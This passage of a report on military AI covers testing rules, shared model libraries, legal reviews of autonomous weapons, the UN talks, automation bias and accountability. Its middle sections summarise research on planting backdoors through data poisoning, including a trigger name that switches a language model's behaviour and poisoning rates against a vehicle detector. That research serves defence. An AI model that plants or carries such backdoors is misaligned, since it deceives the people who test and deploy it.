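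Over an army depot where 5,000 of the 10,000 objects were military vehicles, the same recogniser would produce 4,750 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alerts would be correct. A test set with equal numbers of military and civilian objects would give the same result, which overstates how reliable the alerts would be where military vehicles are rare. Developers have a good reason to collect such balanced sets, because a model needs many examples of a rare object to learn to recognise it. A library should therefore record the rates of missed vehicles and false flags separately, so that users can work out the share of correct alerts for the area where they intend to fly. To make 95% of the alerts correct over the original area, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 2% to about 0.05%.

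### The British rules

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Developers must keep separate data for training, their own tests and verification by a separate team. They must show that a system behaves safely when it leaves its approved conditions, and must test old and new behaviour after an update. Before anyone reuses a model, the person responsible for the risk must know enough about its errors and weaknesses to understand what could go wrong. If gaps in the evidence leave too much risk, staff must not adopt AI.

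Another rule requires a model trained on classified data to be classified at least as highly as that data, which keeps many of the best military models out of any widely shared library.

The ministry admits in its cover note that these demanding standards are in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply have to understand the risk and plan how they will. Each major part of the ministry has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The law firm Burges Salmon describes newer guidance for suppliers on what evidence they need and how to escalate problems. These steps are useful, but outsiders still can't tell how many models have met the full standard.

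The Military Aviation Authority regulates military aircraft. Its 2025 notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It recommends that early systems use models that stay fixed after installation, with conventional software to limit what they can do. For example, a model might choose the aircraft's height while a short handwritten program rejects any height below 100 metres. Engineers can check the program far more thoroughly than the model. For uncrewed aircraft, the amount of scrutiny depends largely on how much danger they pose to other people.

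The authority warns of "significant certification challenges" if safety depends on software that keeps adapting in use. These challenges would hinder wider use of the in-flight retraining from the AUKUS trial. The notice probably wouldn't cover retraining a detector that only marks objects for an analyst, but it would cover retraining one that steers the aircraft.

### The AI Model Arena

Britain also has a shared service for comparing suppliers' models, the AI Model Arena. The ministry's Defence AI Centre developed it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund. The service went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

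The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once on the same military tasks. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* lists four categories: performance, reliability, robustness and security. Roughly, these cover how often a model is right, how consistent it is, how it copes with poor or unfamiliar inputs, and whether an opponent could deceive it or tamper with it. Advai (2025) says the tests use changing scenarios with incomplete data and attempts at deception, rather than a fixed set of clean images. Advai is describing its own product, but these are the right conditions to test.

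A supplier whose model tests well moves further into the buying process, but the model needs fuller testing before it is cleared for use. For example, the Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a notice from September 2026, opened a competition for software that detects military objects from drones in a swarm. Taskforce RAID, the AI unit under the head of the armed forces, sponsored the competition. Suppliers had from 16 September to 11 October to show how their models performed. Those that progressed were to spend the second half of October working with military users and more representative data, and the ministry plans to continue with the successful ones in early 2027. Stotles, a website that tracks public tenders, gives the value as £2.5 million.

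Judging suppliers by measured results is a clear improvement on judging written proposals, and it helps small firms that are better at writing software than at writing bids. But the top score among many models is usually partly luck. Suppose 100 models would each find 85% of vehicles in the long run, and the ministry tests each on 400 vehicles. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 100 will score about 89% or 90%, although it is no better than the rest. Retesting the top few models on new pictures removes most of this overestimate, and the ministry can do this in the competition's later stages.

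### American rules and the staff to apply them

The Pentagon has detailed rules for testing AI, but since 2025 it has cut the staff who oversee testing and made it easier to waive the rules. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep an independent data set that developers never see. The data set must include conditions missing from the training data and grow over time. Testers must also try the model inside the complete system, with its human operators, and continue testing once it is in service.

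The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because methods for testing them were not yet mature. These are large gaps today, because Centaur, the Helsing agent that flew Saab's Gripen E, was trained with reinforcement learning, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service uses generative models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses the problems of removing human operators, but covers tests during development, not the later trials under realistic conditions.

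In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, named testing and certification among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate. A monthly board can waive requirements that are not set by statute. These presumably include much of the 2024 manual, which the department wrote itself, but not tests that Congress requires by law. The department also tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which roughly means AI that does not quite do what people intend. There is a reasonable argument for speed, since slow approval can leave troops with worse tools in a war.

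The strategy expects new commercial models to be tested within 30 days, whatever their use. That can be enough for a tool that drafts memos, because testers who already have thousands of stored questions with known answers can run them overnight, and mistakes in memos are usually easy to correct. It is too short for a model that helps choose targets or direct a swarm. Completing 300 live trials in 30 days, for example, would mean running ten every day, with no time to investigate a failure.

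The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, oversees how the armed services test their weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, as Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reported. He told the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

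| Authorised civilian posts at DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The office also cut the number of weapon programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. As a result, its workload rose only from about three programmes per post before the staff cuts to nearly four in January 2026, counting administrative posts. Staff told GAO that they had received programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. In its annual report, DOT&E called for investment in test staff with skills in AI and other fields.

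### One fault in many aircraft

Sharing a model makes failures rarer but larger. Suppose ten types of aircraft each need a vehicle detector, and any detector has a 2% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. If each type has its own detector, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but the chance that all ten are faulty is practically zero. If all ten types share one detector, the chance of a fault is 2%, but a fault would affect every type. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault in a shared component makes many systems fail together.

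The average number of faulty types is the same in both cases, so a mapping agency might prefer the shared detector. An air force also has to consider an opponent who is looking for the fault. Camouflage that defeats one detector in ten is of limited use to that opponent, but if all the detectors share the fault, the same camouflage could hide an army from the whole fleet.

Models bought from different companies are not necessarily independent, because they may all be adapted from the same open-weight model and share its blind spots. A model can also pass on behaviour to another model through the data it generates. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and a reader would have seen nothing wrong with them. The researchers mixed them with 100,000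 ordinary lists and trained a copy of the original model on the mixture. The copy then answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained a particular name, and never otherwise.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant a fault by adding manipulated examples to the training data, which is known as data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular cue. Ordinary tests usually miss backdoors because they don't contain the cue.

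Estimates of how many false examples an attacker needs differ considerably between experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a cue, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

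In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO found it much harder to poison a military vehicle detector. They used 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. When they poisoned 20% of the training pictures, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. When they poisoned 40%, it succeeded up to 52% of the time, but the detector's score on ordinary pictures fell from about 94 to 72 out of 100, which a competent tester would notice.

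The two results may be closer than the percentages suggest, because 40% of such a small collection is fewer than 600 pictures. Neither experiment shows whether a few hundred false pictures would affect a detector trained on five million frames, the size of Ukraine's archive. Still, the low figure for language models is a good reason not to rely on the size of a dataset alone for protection.

Adding clean data can even make poisoning worse. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small program to recognise handwritten digits, using data that included 500 poisoned pictures. It misread 9.8% of the test digits that carried a particular mark. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures, it misread 60.5% of them, apparently because the contrast helped it single out the mark. The team tested only small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean and poisoned data were very similar,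 as pictures in a military archive often would be. Library staff who check each contribution separately could therefore approve two data sets that are harmful only in combination, so they also need to test the model trained on the mixture.

Software can help find tampered pictures. Liezenga and colleagues built a program that, when given a tampered picture and a clean one, rated the tampered one as more suspicious 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the data set. But half the pictures in their test were tampered with. If only one in 10,000 were, most of the program's alarms would be false, like most of the vehicle alerts in the earlier example.

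EVREN is probably more exposed to data poisoning than Ukraine's Avengers Labs, because thousands of users can upload data to it in return for credits. Users log in through a state website, which should deter some attackers if SSB records who uploaded what. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse the risk of poisoning early and to document the source of all training and test data.

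### Who installs the correction?

Suppose a university laboratory trains a detector, a small firm adapts it, a large contractor installs it on an aircraft and the air force flies it. The laboratory finds that the detector misses vehicles in low sun and releases a corrected version. The firm must adapt the new version, the contractor must test it on the aircraft, and someone must pay them both. Meanwhile, the air force has to decide whether to avoid flying in low sun or accept the fault. If nobody has assigned these jobs in advance, each organisation can reasonably assume that another is dealing with the problem.

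Contracts often need to settle rights to a shared model and its data before delivery. CSIS points out that AI depends on these rights and that its behaviour can change after delivery. A buyer without those rights may find a fault and be unable to correct it. JSP 936 advises staff to consider support, ownership and access to data when they write contracts, but only as good practice. It would be better to make this compulsory for shared models. Thales' *Trusted AI for the Integrated Force* also calls for agreed update routes, clear accountability and test evidence that several projects can reuse. Thales would profit from selling such systems, but reusable evidence would also save small firms a great deal of work, provided they repeat the tests that depend on their own aircraft.

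### One correction for every user

Supporters of shared libraries can reply that a common fault is easier to find and correct. Suppose a fault appears about once in 1,000 flying hours, and each of ten aircraft types flies 100 hours a month. A fault in a detector used by only one type would appear about once every ten months. If all ten types shared the detector, the fault would appear about once a month, and one correction would fix it for all of them. This argument is strong in peacetime but weaker on the first day of a war, when an opponent may exploit a fault that no crew has seen before.

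To correct faults quickly, a ministry also needs a register, besides the library's own records, of which version each aircraft runs, on which chip and camera, and which tests that combination has passed. Crews need a single place to report faults. Engineers should install the corrected version in one squadron first and keep the previous version ready in case the correction makes things worse.

To guard against common-mode failure, a ministry also needs some models that fail in different ways. In the earlier example, the recogniser produced 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. If a second recogniser with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes had to confirm each alert, about 90 correct alerts and 4 false ones would remain, so about 96% would be correct. However, the pair would miss ten vehicles instead of five. If both recognisers were built from the same base model and trained on the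 same pictures, the second might repeat most of the 198 false alerts and so remove few of them. Testers can check for this by running both on the same pictures and counting the mistakes they share, which is a better guide to whether they fail differently than the number of suppliers.

Two independent models cost roughly twice as much to develop as one, and a small aircraft may not have the computing power to run both. A single shared detector is good enough for mapping, or for sorting video that an analyst will check. For software that can start an attack or must keep an aircraft away from an airliner, a ministry should pay for a second model with different training data, or for a conventional safety program that does not rely on a learned model.

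## How much human control over force remains, and who is answerable?

The law of armed conflict governs what people decide about a particular target at a particular moment, so a vehicle detector can pass all its tests and still contribute to an unlawful attack. The rules in the main treaties on the conduct of war apply to an autonomous drone as they do to a rifle, even though the treaties don't mention AI.

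### What the law requires of an attack

Suppose a drone crew sees a lorry that may be carrying shells, parked outside a clinic. The duty of *distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so the crew needs good grounds for believing the lorry serves the enemy's forces. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying one load of shells would hardly justify killing a ward of patients. The duty to take *precautions* requires the crew to do everything feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm, such as waiting until the lorry drives away or calling off the attack if an ambulance pulls up.

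The facts behind these judgements can change within minutes, which is a problem for autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Once someone has activated such a weapon, it strikes whatever matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or where or when. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Governments disagree about when an "attack" legally begins, but if nobody can communicate with the weapon after launch, a person can only make the judgement beforehand.

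A weapon that could be defensible to use for ten minutes could be reckless to use for six hours, even with the same error rate, because it has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 30 civilian vehicles an hour cross the area, and the software mistakes one in 200 for a military vehicle. In ten minutes five vehicles pass, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 2.5%. In six hours 180 pass, and the chance is about 59% (1 − 0.995¹⁸⁰).

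The type of target matters too. A tank is a military objective by its nature, wherever it is, but a civilian bus becomes one only while it carries soldiers to the front. The ICRC warns that a weapon programmed to strike utility trucks used by enemy soldiers could just as easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

### What a weapons review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain, Ukraine, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States and Türkiye are not, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that the Geneva Conventions themselves also create a duty to review, because they oblige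 every state to ensure respect for the law.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army officers, explains that American military lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned category. The lawyers can also recommend limits on its use or extra training. A small drone with an ordinary explosive charge will usually pass the tests on suffering and banned categories, so the review is mostly about whether it is indiscriminate. To decide that, lawyers need to know how often the software picks the wrong object, and in what conditions. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the manufacturer often holds this evidence and may treat it as a trade secret.

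Frequent updates make the review harder. The officers describe a scenario in which enemy crews put tyres on their tanks, friendly sensors stop recognising the tanks, and engineers want to send out corrected software within hours. Under Army policy, soldiers who modify a weapon invalidate its legal opinion if the change substantially alters its intended use or anticipated effects. The ICRC would require a new review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. This rule is stricter because retraining a detector nearly always changes what it selects, at least slightly.

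A model that has learned from the tyre update to associate tyres with tanks might also pick out a farm trailer loaded with tyres. This risk is easy to miss because the intended target is still a tank. Reviewing every version centrally isn't practical. If engineers issue a version each week and lawyers take four weeks to review each one, the version at the front will always be about four ahead of the latest one approved.

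The two officers propose letting unit lawyers carry out preliminary reviews, letting regional headquarters approve changes to a system that has already passed review, and creating a board to fast-track urgent cases. This would be faster, but a unit's lawyer advises the commander who wants the update, and probably can't test a model. As a workable compromise, headquarters could approve the base system together with a fixed set of tests and limits on area, duration and type of target. A retrained model that passes those tests could then be sent to the front with the unit lawyer's approval, while adding a new type of target would require a full review. The tests should include many civilian objects that resemble the targets, such as the trailer.

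A review also can't settle how much human involvement the law *ought* to require because, as Goussac and Liivoja note, it only applies existing rules. Governments have to decide that in their own policies or in a treaty.

### What six governments have promised

**United States.** Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, and it lets commanders and officials decide what level of human judgement is "appropriate". Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the approval in urgent cases. The White House's deadline for updating the directive passed in early September without a new public text.

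A Senate panel has backed its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though its approval does not make them law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A command created to use autonomous systems will probably press for quicker approvals.

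**United Kingdom.** The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Ministers have said Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In 2024 they declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition of such weapons, so it is hard to say what would break this promise.

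**Türkiye.** Türkiye has no well-known equivalent of the American directive. It has endorsed the US-led Political Declaration of 2023, a non-binding set of principles for military AI that includes legal reviews. It abstained that year when a UN General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons.

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack concerns the KARGU, a drone made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones including the KARGU-2 had pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and described a "fire, forget and find" capability. STM replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator gives the order. Many headlines overstated the evidence, since the panel did not establish that any KARGU had chosen a target by itself.

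Ukraine has endorsed the same declaration, and its pilots usually still pick the target. But Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were "a logical and inevitable next step", which does not seem to commit Ukraine to keeping a person in the loop.

In 2018 Chinese diplomats called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper they described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can expand its own abilities by learning. A ban using this definition would prohibit almost nothing that an army plans to buy, because few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't switch off.

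Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient and opposes new binding rules. In a 2024 paper to the UN talks, cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it argued that discussions must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. A group of government experts produced a detailed draft this summer. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. It would also have required human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied conditions.

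The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The second restriction had appeared in earlier drafts before negotiators removed it. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricting where, when and for how long armies may use the rest.

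The convention's review conference in November was supposed to turn this work into treaty negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia objected to negotiating at all.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still directed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but the commitment to make it binding had been dropped. By 3.30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m., according to a Guardian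 report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Three days later, its president argued for human control at the UN Security Council (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

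The Red Cross has the better reading of the result. Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as they did this year, so binding rules under this convention are unlikely before 2029. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states felt threatened and gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the landmine ban.

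The ICRC's preferred precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed before anyone used such weapons widely. It is encouraging, but armies gave up little by accepting that ban and would give up much more by limiting autonomous drones, which they are already buying.

### The case for more autonomy

The most practical argument against requiring a person to approve each strike is that drones can lose their links. Under such a rule, a cheap jammer can stop every armed drone in the area from attacking, which would put an army at a serious disadvantage against an opponent without the rule. Letting a pilot choose the target before the link fails helps with a parked vehicle, but not with one that appears afterwards.

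Defence against missiles can leave a person no time to decide whether to fire. A missile detected 6 km away and travelling at 300 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. Navies have used automatic guns against such missiles for decades, usually with someone supervising, and even the ICRC does not propose to ban these guns.

Autonomy could also protect operators. Pilots of small drones often work within a few kilometres of the front, and in Ukraine both sides hunt them. Aircraft that need less attention let fewer people operate them from farther back.

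*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) also reports supporters' claim that AI will lead to better decisions, making operations more accurate and improving compliance with the law. Software doesn't get tired, frightened or vengeful, and an uncrewed aircraft can wait before firing because no crew is at risk. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing.

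### The case for strict limits

If 5,000 drones share the same software, they can all misread a surrender in the same way, whereas a frightened soldier who misreads one makes a single mistake. Surrender is also much harder to recognise than a tank, because people give up in many different ways and may be wounded, unarmed or both. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

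The ICRC says that in the most technologically advanced of recent wars "we have not seen better outcomes for civilians", despite hopes of greater precision. That is a fair challenge to arms makers' advertising, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the technology, because civilian deaths also depend on whether the fighting takes place in cities and how much harm commanders are prepared to accept. A weapon accurate to within a metre can also hit the wrong building if the target was chosen in error.

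Opponents also fear escalation. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. Two opposing automatic systems might respond to an error before anyone had time to question it.

A related worry is that leaders will use force more readily when their own people are safe. The evidence is mixed. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Having nobody aboard made the drone easier to send, but it also reduced the pressure to retaliate when it was lost.

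### Facts and values

Many of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence could narrow them. Others would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does software misidentify targets less often than crews do? | Fact | Trials of both on the same scenes, with many civilians in them |
| Can a user predict what the weapon will do for six hours? | Fact | Long tests in the intended conditions |
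| Do uncrewed weapons make wars more likely? | Fact, but hard to measure | Records of how leaders decided in past crises |
| May a machine select a person to kill if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers? | Value | No test |
| How much risk should soldiers bear to keep a person in the decision? | Value | Public debate |

The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons that target people on both legal and ethical grounds. If software someday recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do, the legal argument would be much weaker, but the ethical objection to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines would remain. Someone who thinks only the number of wrongful deaths matters would then have to favour the machine, unlike someone who thinks each person is owed a human decision. The case for limiting where and for how long autonomous weapons operate rests on error rates that both sides can measure,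 so it doesn't depend on this dispute.

### When approval is only a button

A human approval step is the usual compromise between the two camps. It protects civilians only if the person sometimes says no for good reasons, and experiments suggest that this is hard.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave more than 500 people a simulated drone task. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as friend or enemy, then had to classify an unmarked one from memory. A robot then gave a randomly chosen classification. When it differed from theirs, participants reversed their decision about 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

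People with an automated aid may also stop checking for problems themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same problems without an aid.

A short training course on AI could do harm by leading people to rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

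None of these participants was making a real decision to kill, and trained officers may do better. But real operations add pressures that are absent in a laboratory. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to question what their screens showed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a militant by a program called Lavender, often checking only that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that such systems were only tools for analysts.

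Too many alerts wear out a reviewer's attention, as the earlier example of 20 aircraft reporting to one operator suggested, but reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of target objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A person checking a very accurate machine is in the second situation, because nearly every suggestion is right. The total number of errors may still be small, but the person catches a smaller share of them, so a ministry shouldn't treat the approval step as a strong second safeguard.

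An army can test how well officers check the targets a machine suggests by mixing in deliberately wrong ones during an exercise. If an officer approves four of five wrong targets mixed into 40 suggestions, the approval step is a formality. The officer also needs information that did not come from the machine, such as the date of the satellite picture or a report from someone who has seen the building, and must be able to refuse a target without damaging their career.

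### The school in Minab

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab, raising questions about human control and accountability.

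Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both could be true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the software could have worked as designed and passed on an error that people had failed to correct. Palantir may also be right that nobody has shown a fault, but the relevant evidence remains secret.

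The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Without them, outsiders cannot establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how old the underlying information was, who received the warnings or how long anyone spent on the decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

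A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long people spent on each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets months before. But a person who spends half an hour on the same outdated file the machine used will probably reach the same wrong answer.

New rules on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered this strike. Maven supports human decisions and does not release weapons, and the ICRC explicitly excludes such tools from its paper on autonomous weapons. Diplomats could therefore agree to everything the ICRC asks for without covering software like Maven. The existing duty to verify a target applied whatever software the planners used.

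### Who answers for a mistake?

A state is responsible under international law for unlawful attacks by its forces, whether the error began with a soldier or a program. In practice, victims abroad seldom find a court that can order the state to pay compensation.

Convicting an individual of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, and a commander who relied in good faith on a faulty model would usually have neither. The same gap in criminal liability exists without AI. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but prosecuted none, because investigators concluded that the crew had not known it was a hospital.

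Autonomy makes it harder to say who is answerable, because more people each make part of the decision. One engineer may choose the training images, another may retrain the model a week before it is used, a lawyer may approve the base system, and a lieutenant may activate the weapon without being told how it works. Commanders are answerable for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but software cannot commit a crime. American law also often shields contractors from liability for equipment they built to the government's specifications.

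Armed forces could narrow the accountability gap without waiting for a treaty. For every autonomous weapon, they could name the officer who approved the types of target, the one who accepted the latest update, and the one who activated it, and record what each of them knew. Investigators could then discipline someone for carelessness even where no court could convict. An officer who has to sign for an update also has a reason to ask how often the updated weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

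## Who checks these programmes, and have they delivered?

A record of who approved an update helps only if someone outside the chain of command can read it. Parliaments, auditors, test offices, courts and journalists can each examine part of a defence programme. When the programme involves military AI, they usually learn its cost and due date but much less about whether the technology works.

### Who can look inside

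Members of parliament vote on funding and question ministers, but ministers can decline to discuss performance in public. State auditors carry out financial audits to check that a ministry spent its money lawfully and recorded it correctly, and a programme can pass one without ever having produced a working drone. They also carry out performance audits to assess what the ministry got for its money.

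Test offices come closest to showing whether these programmes have delivered, because their staff watch the equipment in use. But they normally belong to the ministry whose equipment they test, and a minister can shrink them, as Hegseth did with the Pentagon's test office.

Courts act only when someone sues. Much of the public evidence on whether a supplier could switch off a military model exists because Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Journalists can find failures that officials left out, but their sources may be biased because they lost an argument inside the ministry or are selling a rival product.

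Accident investigators are an underrated check on these programmes. After several of the British Army's Watchkeeper drones crashed, the Defence Safety Authority published detailed inquiries into what the aircraft's systems and crews had done. When object-recognition software misses a lorry, there is no crash, so nobody opens an inquiry. Ministries could investigate serious misidentifications in the same way as crashes.

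Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knew how much jamming defeats a drone could work out how many jammers to buy. A ministry can keep that figure from the public and still show it to auditors with security clearance.

Contractor ownership can also keep information from the ministry itself. British policy gives the Ministry of Defence access to a model's weights and training data, but CSIS points out that this offers no protection if the supplier refuses to cooperate or goes out of business. The ministry's standard contract terms cover patents, designs and technical documents, which are little help to an auditor who needs the training data. CSIS proposes that suppliers leave copies of the data, weights and settings with a neutral third party. It also wants them to disclose which general-purpose models their products contain and which countries the computing takes place in. Small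 firms may resist because their intellectual property is often all they have to sell, so the ministry would probably have to limit the requirement to larger contracts or pay for it.

### The military exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the maker is a ministry or a private company.

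The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a French firm sells the same vehicle detector to the army and a motorway operator, the firm must follow the Act because the product also has a civilian use, but the Act does not restrict how the army uses it. A separate version built only for the army falls outside the Act unless the firm later sells it to the police.

The Act requires makers of civilian systems that it classes as high-risk to manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight and report serious incidents. No EU regulator can require these things for a purely military system. An army that adapts a commercial language model benefits indirectly from the developer's duties for the civilian product, but those duties don't cover what the army does with the model.

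Lawmakers justified the exemption by arguing that national security belongs to the member states and that international law suits military AI better. The first argument is sound under EU law, but the second is weaker, because the law of armed conflict governs attacks and contains little about what records a software company must keep. Those requirements are left to national rules and contracts. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside the EU can also join, excludes national defence too.

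Britain, Türkiye and the United States are not EU members, so the exemption affects them mainly when their firms sell in Europe. Any defence ministry could copy the Act's duties on records and incident reports into its contracts without a new law.

### Britain: what Parliament found

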